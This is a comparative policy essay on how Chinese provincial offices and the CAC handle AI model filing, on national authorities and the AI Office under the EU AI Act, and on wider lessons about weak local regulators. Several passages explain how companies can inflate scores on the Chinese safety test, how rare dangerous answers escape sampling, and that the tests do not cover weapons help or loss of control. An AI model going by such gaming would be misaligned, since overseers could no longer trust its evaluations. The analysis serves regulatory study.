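Suppose a company in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, has trained its own chatbot. It first assesses the training data and the model. Companies already had to submit a report on this self-assessment under AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the February 2024 document on which the standard builds.

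The company has to sample each data source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The questions must cover 31 types of risk. The standard's reference methods then set these minimum samples and pass marks:

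| What the testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
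| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by blocking every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model must answer nearly all of them. India's rules on removing online posts have no comparable check on excessive caution.

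The company has considerable control over how hard the main test is. The minimum numbers of questions for the 31 risk types add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the company can write the other 870 on subjects it chooses and make them easy. The standard also suggests using risky test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company trains and tests on the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned those answers.

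An independent test by the province could reveal this. The company gives the provincial office documents including its test questions, keyword lists and data-labelling rules. Pi and colleagues describe several rounds of offline consultation and testing between the company and local officials, although no law explicitly provides for them. The researchers could not observe how officials verify the submissions or whether officials have the capacity to do so, so it is uncertain how often officials write their own questions.

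The application then goes to the CAC in Beijing. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a consultancy's guide, gives a combined time of three to six months for the provincial and national reviews. If the CAC approves the application, the company gets a filing number, which it must display with the model's name in the app or on its product page.

Every two months the CAC announces the new filings and adds them to the public register, a set of Word documents that people have to download one by one. The register lists each company and service but not the test results. After an important model update, the company has to organise another safety assessment, but it does this in-house.

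### Registration for services built on a filed model

Many companies do not train their own model. A travel agency might build a booking assistant that sends customers' questions to Baidu's model and displays the answers. If that model has already completed its filing, the agency only needs to register the assistant with its local cyberspace office. The agency then receives an "online launch number", according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, and the CAC does not have to approve the product.

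This spares provincial officials from testing the same model hundreds of times. It also relies on a model that passed once behaving as well in another developer's product, which is doubtful if that developer gives it different instructions or connects it to unreliable documents.

Both lists have grown quickly. The earlier figures below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

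| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local offices registered 224 applications in September and October 2026. They had registered 46 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. A national campaign may explain part of the increase. In July the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times as many as the two lists contained at the end of June.

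Some of the 14,000 may already have been on the lists and broken other rules, and others may not have needed to file. Still, the number suggests that many AI products reached the public without going through a provincial office.

### The distribution across provinces

Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai account for most filed services. The table uses local announcements in Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) and Eastmoney's *上海市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

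| Place | Filed services | Date in 2026 | Share of the national total for 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 325 | 28 October | 26% |
| Guangdong | 266 | 24 November | 21% |
| Shanghai | 213 | 11 November | 17% |

The dates do not match, and Guangdong added 36 services in its last announcement. Without the November additions, the three places would have about 61 percent of the total instead of 65. Either way, the other 28 provincial-level governments on the mainland average only 16 or 17 filed services each.

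Staff in the Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai offices have seen hundreds of applications and can recognise a weak one from experience, while an official in a province with five filings may meet each problem for the first time. Filing counts are otherwise a poor measure of an office's capacity. AI companies cluster in the big technology centres, so a province with few filings may have a weak office or simply few applicants.

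A better measure would compare the number of applications each office received with its staff, its decisions and the time it took to make them. The CAC's notices list only the services that succeeded, so readers cannot use them to distinguish a province that rejects half of its applicants from one that rejects none.

### Speed, strictness and technical help

There is little public evidence on how provincial offices differ, and some of it is publicity. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city also has a telephone line for advice and applications. Its average is shorter than the consultancy's estimate of three to six months, but it may leave out the national review or the time companies spend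 preparing.

Any real gain in speed could come from guidance that helps companies send in complete documents, or from the office checking less. Beijing had 216 filed services at the time of the announcement, about 27 percent of the national total. Its share was slightly lower in October, so the faster procedure has not visibly increased its lead.

Provinces differ most clearly in the lighter registration. Guangdong had registered only 47 applications by 20 April 2026, about 9 percent of the national total, although it is one of the three leading places for full filings. Beijing already had 147 in January, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), and Shanghai reached 278 by late November, according to Yicai's *上海市新增14款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Guangdong has a huge technology industry, so it seems unlikely that its companies had built so few applications.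 The provincial office may have started registering them later or put less pressure on companies to register.

Provincial officials also have a reason to be lenient, because delaying a promising local company goes against what local leaders want. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong, offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) for each registered algorithm. In July 2026, Xiamen, Wuhan and Hangzhou published draft measures to promote AI.

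Outside testers could supply skills that a small office lacks. The standard is meant for "third-party evaluation institutions" as well as for companies and regulators, but hardly any public evidence shows which provinces use them, who pays them or how often their results differ from the companies' own. The experience with auditors in Gujarat is a reason to find out who chooses and pays the testers.

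### Central control or simple tests

The system works in that it handles many applications and companies take it seriously. One explanation is central control. Provinces cannot approve a new model themselves, so a careless office risks having the CAC reject applications it recommended. The CAC is also the office of the Communist Party's central commission for cyberspace affairs, which gives provincial officials another reason to follow its instructions.

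How much control this gives depends on how closely the CAC reviews each application. In September and October 2026 it completed 133 filings, or about three per working day. Repeating every test at that rate would take a large staff, so the CAC probably relies heavily on the provinces' work and looks closely at only some cases. The notices do not include the share of provincial recommendations it overturns, which would help show how closely it reviews them.

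Another explanation is that the tests are simple enough to delegate. An official does not need to understand how a language model works to count unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. Much of the remaining review involves checking that a company has the right records, including records of its searches for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. An official can confirm that these records exist without being able to judge the quality of the searches.

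Counting unacceptable answers is easy only after someone has decided which answers are unacceptable. The standard's risks include "harming the national image", and two officials could well disagree about whether a critical answer on economic policy does that. However, cyberspace offices have long experience in judging online content, so the task China gave them is close to their existing work, whereas Brazil's small towns had to build data protection from nothing.

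Comparing the two procedures gives a rough test of whether central control is the main explanation. If it is, provinces should differ more in registration, which they handle alone, than in full filing. Guangdong's low number of registrations fits this, but it is one figure from one province, and registration also involves much less checking than full filing.

The most plausible reading is that simple tests make the work possible for provincial offices, while the CAC's final decision gives them a reason to do it properly. The ban on launching without a filing also matters a great deal, because a staff shortage at a provincial office keeps a company's product off the market, whereas a shortage at a data protection authority lets companies carry on as before. This gives the company a strong reason to prepare the documents well and do most of the testing itself. The large number of products in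 the CAC's campaign suggests that this pressure works less well on companies willing to launch without permission.

### Content risks and dangerous capabilities

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement;
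- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

The list has no separate item for help with biological or chemical weapons, for cyberattacks, or for a model that escapes human control. Some dangerous answers would still count as violations. For example, instructions for making a poison could fall under the item on danger to people's health, but the standard does not require any test question about poisons.

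The pass marks would be unsuitable for such risks in any case. A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if those answers are rude or inaccurate. But a model would also pass, with a score of 99.9 percent, if it gave a workable plan for a biological weapon in one answer and answered the other 999 questions perfectly. And if a model fails on one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has less than a 10 percent chance of finding the failure.

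The tests also assess a model's written answers to questions, while some of the most serious risks depend on what it can do when given tools and time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of legal regimes, concludes that China's rules do not cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. To find out whether an agent can break into a computer network, testers have to give it a realistic network and let it try. Few provincial offices are likely to have staff who can set up such a test and interpret the result.

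The 2024 technical document required companies to pay close attention to "long-term risks", but the 2025 standard has no such requirement. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce some of the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The review's timing also limits it. A company files before it offers a service to the public, but it may already have used the model internally for months. A comprehensive AI law could require earlier checks. Such a law has been in the State Council's legislative plans since 2023, and the national planning agency called for faster work on it in July 2026, but it had not passed by that autumn.

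China could add tests of dangerous capabilities to the existing procedure without asking the provinces to run them. The CAC has already extended filing from recommendation algorithms to generative AI, and more recently to AI on phones and chatbots that imitate human companions. Since every new public model has to pass through the CAC, a national team could test the few most capable ones while provincial offices continue to check the content of the rest.

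## The EU AI Act: national authorities and the shift of powers to Brussels

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities are responsible for most AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, while the European Commission supervises the general-purpose models on which many of these systems run. The two levels therefore mostly supervise different things, whereas in China a provincial office and the national regulator both examine the same chatbot. Researchers whom Marcelin cites consider the national authorities' role dominant and see a risk of uneven enforcement.

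In July 2026 the EU moved supervision of some AI systems from the member states to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The same regulation postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI, partly because many member states had not set up their national authorities.

### What each state has to provide

Every member state needs at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. It can give these jobs to any kind of public body, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*.

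Notifying authorities approve and monitor notified bodies, the organisations that test certain products before sale. Market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor these systems remotely, demand data sets and source code, and order corrections. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation.

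The high-risk systems that need an outside test are mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already require one, such as medical devices. Developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including hiring software. A market surveillance inspector may therefore be the first outsider to examine such a system.

Article 70 of the Act requires both kinds of authority to be independent and to have adequate money, equipment and staff. Together, the permanent staff must understand AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Every two years, governments must report to the Commission what resources the authorities have and whether these are adequate. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, sent governments instructions for these reports.

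The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff but sets no minimum number, so a government can call almost any number adequate. The GDPR has a similar requirement, yet most data protection authorities have reported that they have too few staff.

### How many states have named their authorities

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities under the AI Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most were running late a week before the deadline. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states.

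The Future of Life Institute keeps a more detailed tracker. On 17 June 2026 it rated nine states "clear" because they had designated both kinds of authority. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had designated none. The table compares these ratings with the Commission's list as it stood in April.

| Status in June 2026 | Contact point on the Commission's list | No contact point on the list |
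|---|---|---|
| Clear (9) | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Slovenia* | Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta |
| Partial (12) | Latvia, Luxembourg*, Spain* | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| None designated (6) | – | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

(An asterisk means that the Commission considered the national decision still pending.)

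Only five states are in both the group of eight and the group of nine. One reason is that a state can name its contact point, the one market surveillance authority that deals with the public and other governments, before it has a notifying authority. The Commission also seems to update its list slowly. It still marked Slovenia as pending in April, although the Slovenian law had been in force since November 2025.

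Germany has since joined the clear group, because its implementing law took effect on 29 July (Techkoll, *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll*, 2026). That brings the group to ten states, or nine if Denmark does not belong in it. There seems to be no later full count, and the number in December 2026 may well be higher. The lower house of the Polish parliament, for example, passed its bill in June.

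These numbers are a poor guide to capacity. Spain set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023, two years before the deadline, but counts as partial because it has not finished the law that would name its notifying authority. Hungary counts as clear because a government decree gave market surveillance to the minister for enterprise development. A minister responsible for promoting businesses may find it hard to supervise them with the independence Article 70 requires.

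The six states without any authority are not the Union's weakest administrations. They include Austria and Belgium, which are rich, and Estonia, which is well known for its digital government. Slow legislation and disputes over who should get the job probably contributed more to their delay than a lack of capable officials did.

All 27 states have completed the simpler task of listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and ombudsmen. The lists range from one body each in Hungary and Latvia to 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain. Naming these bodies took almost no effort because they already existed.

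Since July 2026, a fundamental rights body that wants a developer's AI Act documents has to ask the market surveillance authority for them. In a member state without such an authority, the body has nobody to ask, though it may still be able to get the documents under other laws.

### The conflict over Denmark

Denmark seems to have been one of the first countries to finish designating its authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, a Danish law in force since 2 August 2025 made the Agency for Digital Government both the notifying authority and the coordinating market surveillance authority. It also gave some of the supervision to the data protection authority and the court administration.

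A year later, the responsible ministry told a news agency that it was still working on naming the Danish authorities. The previous government had introduced a bill on supervision, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the ministry hoped to reintroduce the bill in the next parliamentary year.

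Both accounts could be correct. The news report is about the transparency rules that began to apply in August 2026, such as the duty to label deepfakes. The 2025 law may cover only the parts of the AI Act that applied at the time, including the bans on the most harmful uses. If so, Denmark has authorities for only some of the rules, which the "clear" rating does not show. Other states in that group could have similar gaps.

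The gap already affects companies and citizens. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's data ethics council, pointed out that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no proper way to complain. A director at Dansk Industri, the country's main business association, objected that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and need an authority that can advise them.

### One authority in Cyprus, fifteen in Ireland

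Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the contact point. Ireland made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities and has four notifying authorities. A minister was its first contact point, and the government planned to hand that role to a new national AI office by August 2026.

In Cyprus, companies know which office to contact, and the few AI specialists the state can hire will work in one place. But an office that regulates telecommunications has little expertise in medical devices or schools. It also approves the testers and later inspects the products they have passed, so if it finds a dangerous product, it may have to admit that it approved a bad tester.

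Ireland's arrangement makes better use of existing knowledge, since a medicines inspector already understands how hospitals use a device. AI expertise is harder to spread over so many offices. If each of the 15 bodies employed one expert for each of the seven subjects in Article 70, Ireland would need 105 people. One person can cover several subjects and the bodies can share staff, but someone has to organise the sharing. How well the arrangement works therefore depends largely on whether the new AI office has specialists to lend or only coordinates the other bodies.

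Other member states are considering arrangements like Ireland's. The Dutch government has proposed ten authorities, and a Latvian ministry has suggested between 12 and 14. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* puts the EU total at about 2,000 authorities, each of which could interpret the Act differently. Many of them will presumably see an AI product only rarely, so the figure overstates the number of active AI regulators, and many inspectors will get little practice.

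### Infringement cases

A state that fails to designate its authorities breaks EU law, and the Commission can open an infringement procedure. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the government two months to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send a second warning and then refer the case to the Court of Justice.

After the deadline, 31 organisations urged the Commission to act, in a letter published by the digital rights group epicenter.works. No news of an infringement case over missing AI Act authorities had appeared by early December 2026. The Commission announces only its most important decisions in its regular press summaries, so it may have opened a case that went unnoticed.

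The European Commission has acted in similar situations. In May 2024, eight months after the Data Governance Act began to apply, it opened cases against 18 states that had not named the authorities responsible for this law on data sharing or shown that those authorities had the necessary powers. In June 2026, more than ten months after the AI Act's deadline, the Future of Life Institute also rated 18 states below "clear".

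The Commission can also be much slower. In November 2026 it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland about the authorities they should have named by the end of 2023 under the EU's deforestation law. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that Bulgaria had named authorities for every product under that law except rubber.

It would have been awkward for the Commission to sue member states over missing authorities while asking them to agree to delay the rules those authorities were supposed to enforce. That excuse is weaker now that the delay is law and other parts of the Act already apply. A case could probably force a government to name an authority, but proving in court that an authority with three employees is inadequate would be much harder.

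### The systems that moved to the AI Office

The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025. Parliament adopted them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

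The regulation rewrites Article 75 of the AI Act and makes the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act.

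The original Act already let the AI Office supervise systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The changes make this power exclusive and extend it to corporate groups and large platforms.

Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if one company made both the model and the system:

- AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts;
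- AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

Most of these areas already have a specialised supervisory authority. The exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

| Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | AI Office |
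| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a start-up builds on an OpenAI model | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| A medical device whose maker also developed the underlying model | National authority |
| A city's own use of ChatGPT in its offices | National authority |

The city in the last row is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. If a welfare office in Lisbon wrongly relies on a chatbot to reject applications, the AI Office may have to examine the chatbot while a Portuguese authority examines how the welfare office used it.

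The AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over its own group of systems. It can order access to a system, enter offices, copy records and impose fines. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. It can also recover the cost of its work from companies that break the rules.

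### National help for a central supervisor

The AI Office still depends on the member states for much of this work. If a company blocks an inspection, the national authority has to help and, where necessary, call the police. Some countries also require a judge's permission. The judge can check whether the search is arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the investigation is necessary. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf, and it needs that authority's help to access a public body's data or AI system.

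Some high-risk systems need an independent test before sale. For systems under the AI Office, the Commission is responsible for the test, but it has to hire a notified body to do it. National notifying authorities approve those bodies, so a shortage of notifying authorities could leave the AI Office without enough approved testers.

A national authority that has good reason to believe a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the law can ask the Office, through the national contact point, to act. The Office has up to four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. It must take "utmost account" of the request but does not have to agree to it.

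This is a weaker position than national regulators have under the GDPR, where their objections can lead to a binding ruling, as in the Facebook case. The European AI Board, in which the states are represented, can only advise and coordinate. If the AI Office is too lenient with a chatbot, no group of national authorities can outvote it.

### The delay of the high-risk duties

The regulation left some dates alone and moved others.

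| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans on harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

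For many systems, the delay will last longer than the 12 or 16 months in the table. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling more copies of the same model. A company that launches its hiring software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

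The regulation's preamble gives late technical standards as one of two main reasons for the delay. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for example, but a developer needs a standard to know which tests to run and what results are good enough. Without one, companies may spend too much or too little on compliance, depending on how cautious they are, and inspectors have no agreed way to judge them.

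The preamble also cites the late creation of national authorities as a reason for the postponement. In some countries, companies would have had no authority to advise them, and nobody would have enforced the rules. But the postponement also covers Cyprus, Lithuania and other states that had named their authorities. Governments that missed the deadline voted in the Council on the postponement, which gave them more time. Reluctant governments can learn from this that the EU may move a deadline if enough states ignore it.

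Late standards were probably a more important reason for the delay than missing authorities. The preamble calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time for the new dates, but sets no new deadline for the missing authorities. Parliament's summary of the vote attributes the delay only to the need for standards and support measures.

Supporters of lighter regulation often argue that the AI Act makes European companies less competitive. The preamble cites competitiveness as a reason to develop joint standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety laws, but not as a reason for the delay, although it mentions rising implementation costs. Many politicians may still have voted for the delay mainly to help European industry, but the law's text cannot show how many.

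### Arguments over centralisation

The practical argument for giving the AI Office more work is that specialists are scarce. A Council of the EU working paper gives the Commission's estimate that member states would together need 117 full-time staff to supervise the systems the Commission wanted to take over. That is just over four people per state, too few to cover all the subjects in Article 70 well, and many of them would be studying the same few chatbots. The estimate comes from the institution that wanted the powers, but states would still duplicate work if the number were half as large.

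The AI Office has to examine the underlying models anyway. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, the cause may be the model, OpenAI's instructions to it or the safeguards around it. One supervisor can examine all three. If supervision were divided, a company could blame the model when talking to a national inspector and blame the application when talking to the AI Office.

A central supervisor would also avoid Ireland's problem with data protection, where one country pays to supervise companies that serve the whole Union. It could make decisions more consistent too. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement are now a bigger challenge for the single market than differences in national rules.

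But moving a task to Brussels does not provide the staff to do it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU's amending regulation promises the Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, which is about as vague as the promise member states make under Article 70.

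The AI Office's limited independence is another weakness. Under the Act's definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, any reference to the Office means the Commission. The Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest developers are based. A commissioner who wants a trade deal could have a reason to postpone a fine, and a separate agency would offer better protection against that.

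The split can also put similar products under different supervisors. Two companies may sell almost identical hiring tools, one using its own general-purpose model and the other using a competitor's. The AI Office supervises the first and a national authority supervises the second. If one supervisor is much stricter, a company might choose its model to avoid that supervisor.

On balance, the transfer makes sense for the large developers' own chatbots, because 27 authorities would otherwise have to learn the same technology and deal with the same few companies. Making the AI Office's powers exclusive is harder to justify. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023 without waiting for Brussels, and it could still do so under the GDPR if personal data were involved. But a national authority that finds ChatGPT breaking the AI Act now has to ask the AI Office to act. Giving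 national authorities an emergency power like the GDPR's urgency procedure would have kept most of the benefits of central supervision and provided some protection if the AI Office is overworked or reluctant to act.

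## What the cases share and where they differ

Moving oversight of chatbots to the AI Office is one way for a central authority to deal with weak local bodies. Central authorities have also overruled local bodies, hosted their data and sent them reminders. These measures often have little to do with what the local bodies lack.

| Case | Role of the local body | What was missing | What the centre could do | Result | Strength of the evidence |
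|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish data protection | Enforcer | Staff and money, perhaps also will before 2022 | Overrule a draft decision | Complaint against Facebook took 4 years 7 months | Good on this complaint, weak on how typical it is |
| German data protection | Enforcer | Specialists, and a binding way to agree | Issue joint resolutions that bind nobody | Regulators disagreed about Microsoft's office software | Good records, few disputes |
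| Brazilian municipalities | Regulated party, informant | Staff, skill and interest | Warn, but not fine | 92% rated low in one state | Broad survey, mostly self-reported |
| Indian state databases | Regulated party, informant | Technical skill in some states | Nothing yet, as the board has no members | Someone altered entries in a register of 80 million people | Weak: press reports, no survey |
| Indian content notices | Enforcer | Legal skill or restraint | Limit who can send notices | Inspector told X to remove a post calling a politician "useless" | Good on this notice, weak on the rest |
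| Indonesian regions | Regulated party | Staff, money and skill | Host their systems | One attack hit 239 public bodies | Good on the attack, weak on everyday security |
| Pollution control in Gujarat | Enforcer | Honest audit reports | Set the limits | Reform made false readings about 80% less likely | Strong: randomised trial |
| Medicines in Tamil Nadu | Enforcer | Regular inspections | Inspect and advise, but not cancel a licence | More than 20 children died | Case history, partly from interested officials |
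| Chinese AI filing | Enforcer | Unknown | Reject any application | 1,245 services filed by October 2026 | Good counts, little on quality |
| EU AI Act | Enforcer | In many states, the authority itself | Sue, postpone duties or take over some systems | 9 of 27 states rated "clear" in June 2026 | Good on appointments, weak on enforcement |

Ireland's regulator needed investigators, but the European Data Protection Board could only correct its draft decisions. In India, CDSCO could tell Tamil Nadu to cancel a licence after children had died, but the state should have been inspecting the factory for years before that. The power of China's internet regulator is better suited to its problem, because it can stop a chatbot that a careless province has let through.

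China's result is also among the hardest to assess, because the regulator does not publish how many applications it rejects. Only the trial in Gujarat had a proper comparison group. The other results come from surveys, official counts and case histories, so it is often unclear how much of a failure the local body itself caused.

### Long chains of approval

In the 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create permanent jobs for minorities in Oakland, California. It planned to finance an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal and hire minority workers. The agency had the money, local leaders seemed to support the plan, and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened, according to *The EDA in Oakland*.

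Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, blamed the number of agreements the project needed, which they counted at about 70. If each had a 95 percent chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all 70 succeeding would be 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3 percent.

The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that people can try again when a request fails. With one retry at the same odds, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The chance that all 70 steps succeed is then about 84 percent (0.9975⁷⁰). Bowen also suggested bundling several approvals into one.

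| Assumption | Chance that everything succeeds |
|---|---|
| 70 steps at 95%, no retry | 3% |
| 70 steps at 95%, one retry at 95% | 84% |
| 70 steps at 95%, one retry at 50% | 17% |
| 10 bundles at 95%, no retry | 60% |

The third row matters because many offices refuse for a reason, such as opposition to the project, and asking them again a month later may not help much. The 84 percent therefore applies best to refusals caused by a missing form or a badly timed meeting.

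*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. According to *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011), hardly anyone has investigated the underlying idea further since Bowen's critique. The calculation is still useful as a warning that small obstacles add up, but it is not a reliable way to forecast whether a particular law will work.

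Retries also take time. If 70 steps follow one another and each takes two weeks, the project needs 140 weeks even when nothing goes wrong. Repeating 5 percent of the steps adds another seven weeks, for a total of almost three years.

In the data protection cases, delay of this kind is more common than outright failure. The complaint against Facebook did lead to a decision, and Indonesia's draft regulation for a data protection agency has reached the president. But Indonesians have no regulator to turn to while the draft is pending.

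Removing steps would not always help, because an approval is worth the delay if the body that gives it sometimes finds a serious mistake. Without the Board's review, the Facebook case would have ended a few months sooner, but with a weaker decision.

### Choice of the weakest regulator

Suppose a company can gain €10 million by breaking a data protection rule, and the fine is €100 million. If the chance of being fined is 20 percent, the expected fine is €20 million, so breaking the rule does not pay. At 2 percent, the expected fine is only €2 million, and breaking the rule does pay. The company breaks even at 10 percent.

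Now suppose that 26 EU countries have odds of 20 percent and one has odds of 2 percent. The average is about 19 percent. But if companies can choose their regulator by choosing where to settle, those that want to break the rule will all go to the weak country, where the odds are 2 percent. Making the other 26 regulators stricter won't change this, but raising the odds in the weak country above 10 percent will remove the incentive to break the rule.

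Slow procedures make this worse. If the company gains €10 million a year from the practice and a case takes four years, it collects €40 million. A 20 percent chance of a fine no longer deters it, because the expected fine is still €20 million.

It is less clear how many companies choose a country for its regulator. The law firm Michalsons advised organisations outside the EU to consider Ireland and gave the data protection authority as one of its six reasons, calling the commissioner at the time, Helen Dixon, "practical". But most of the large American companies had settled in Ireland before the GDPR applied, and low taxes and an English-speaking workforce are sufficient reasons to go there.

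The law also limits the choice. National Law Review's *EDPB versus Ireland* describes an opinion in which the European Data Protection Board stated that a company's main establishment has to meet objective criteria. The company must make its decisions about how it uses personal data at that office, and the office must have the power to carry them out. A mailing address in Dublin is not enough, though a large company can afford to move the people who make these decisions.

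According to the campaign report *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023), eight large technology companies accounted for 87 percent of the cross-border complaints to the Irish regulator. The regulator settled 83 percent of the cross-border complaints it received. If most complaints against these companies end in settlement, they are unlikely to be fined.

Brito Bastos and Pałka propose an EU authority for cases of "common European concern", partly to stop companies from choosing a favorable regulator. National authorities would keep the ordinary cross-border cases. The idea predates the GDPR's problems. According to The Irish Times, Viviane Reding, the EU commissioner who proposed the GDPR, has said that she wanted a central body to handle complaints against large companies, but that individual member states lobbied for the one-stop shop.

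A weak regulator can endanger people elsewhere even if no company chose its state for the weak regulation. Sresan's cough syrup came from a factory in Tamil Nadu, but most of the children who died lived in Madhya Pradesh. In a national market, families depend on the inspectors in the state where the factory is.

### Overloaded officials

In *The Political Economy of Bureaucratic Overload* (2020), Dasgupta and Kapur describe local officials who often have far too few resources for everything they are responsible for. Explanations of poor implementation often start instead from corruption or capture by local elites. Dasgupta and Kapur surveyed rural development officials across India and used diaries to record how the officials spent their working days. Offices with fewer resources carried out programmes less well, plausibly because the officials had too little time to manage them. The comparison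 is not an experiment, so harder conditions in the places with poorly equipped offices could explain some of the difference.

Suppose an official works 40 hours a week and has five duties that would each take 20 hours. Sharing the time equally would mean doing 40 percent of each. But if a minister is waiting for a report and residents are queuing for a service, those two duties will probably get all 40 hours. Data protection is easy to leave until last because neglecting it draws no complaints until there is a breach.

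Now the government pays for a half-time colleague, which increases the office's working hours by 50 percent. The colleague takes on the third duty, and data protection still gets no time. Someone who evaluated only data protection would conclude that extra staff do not help, although the office is doing more work.

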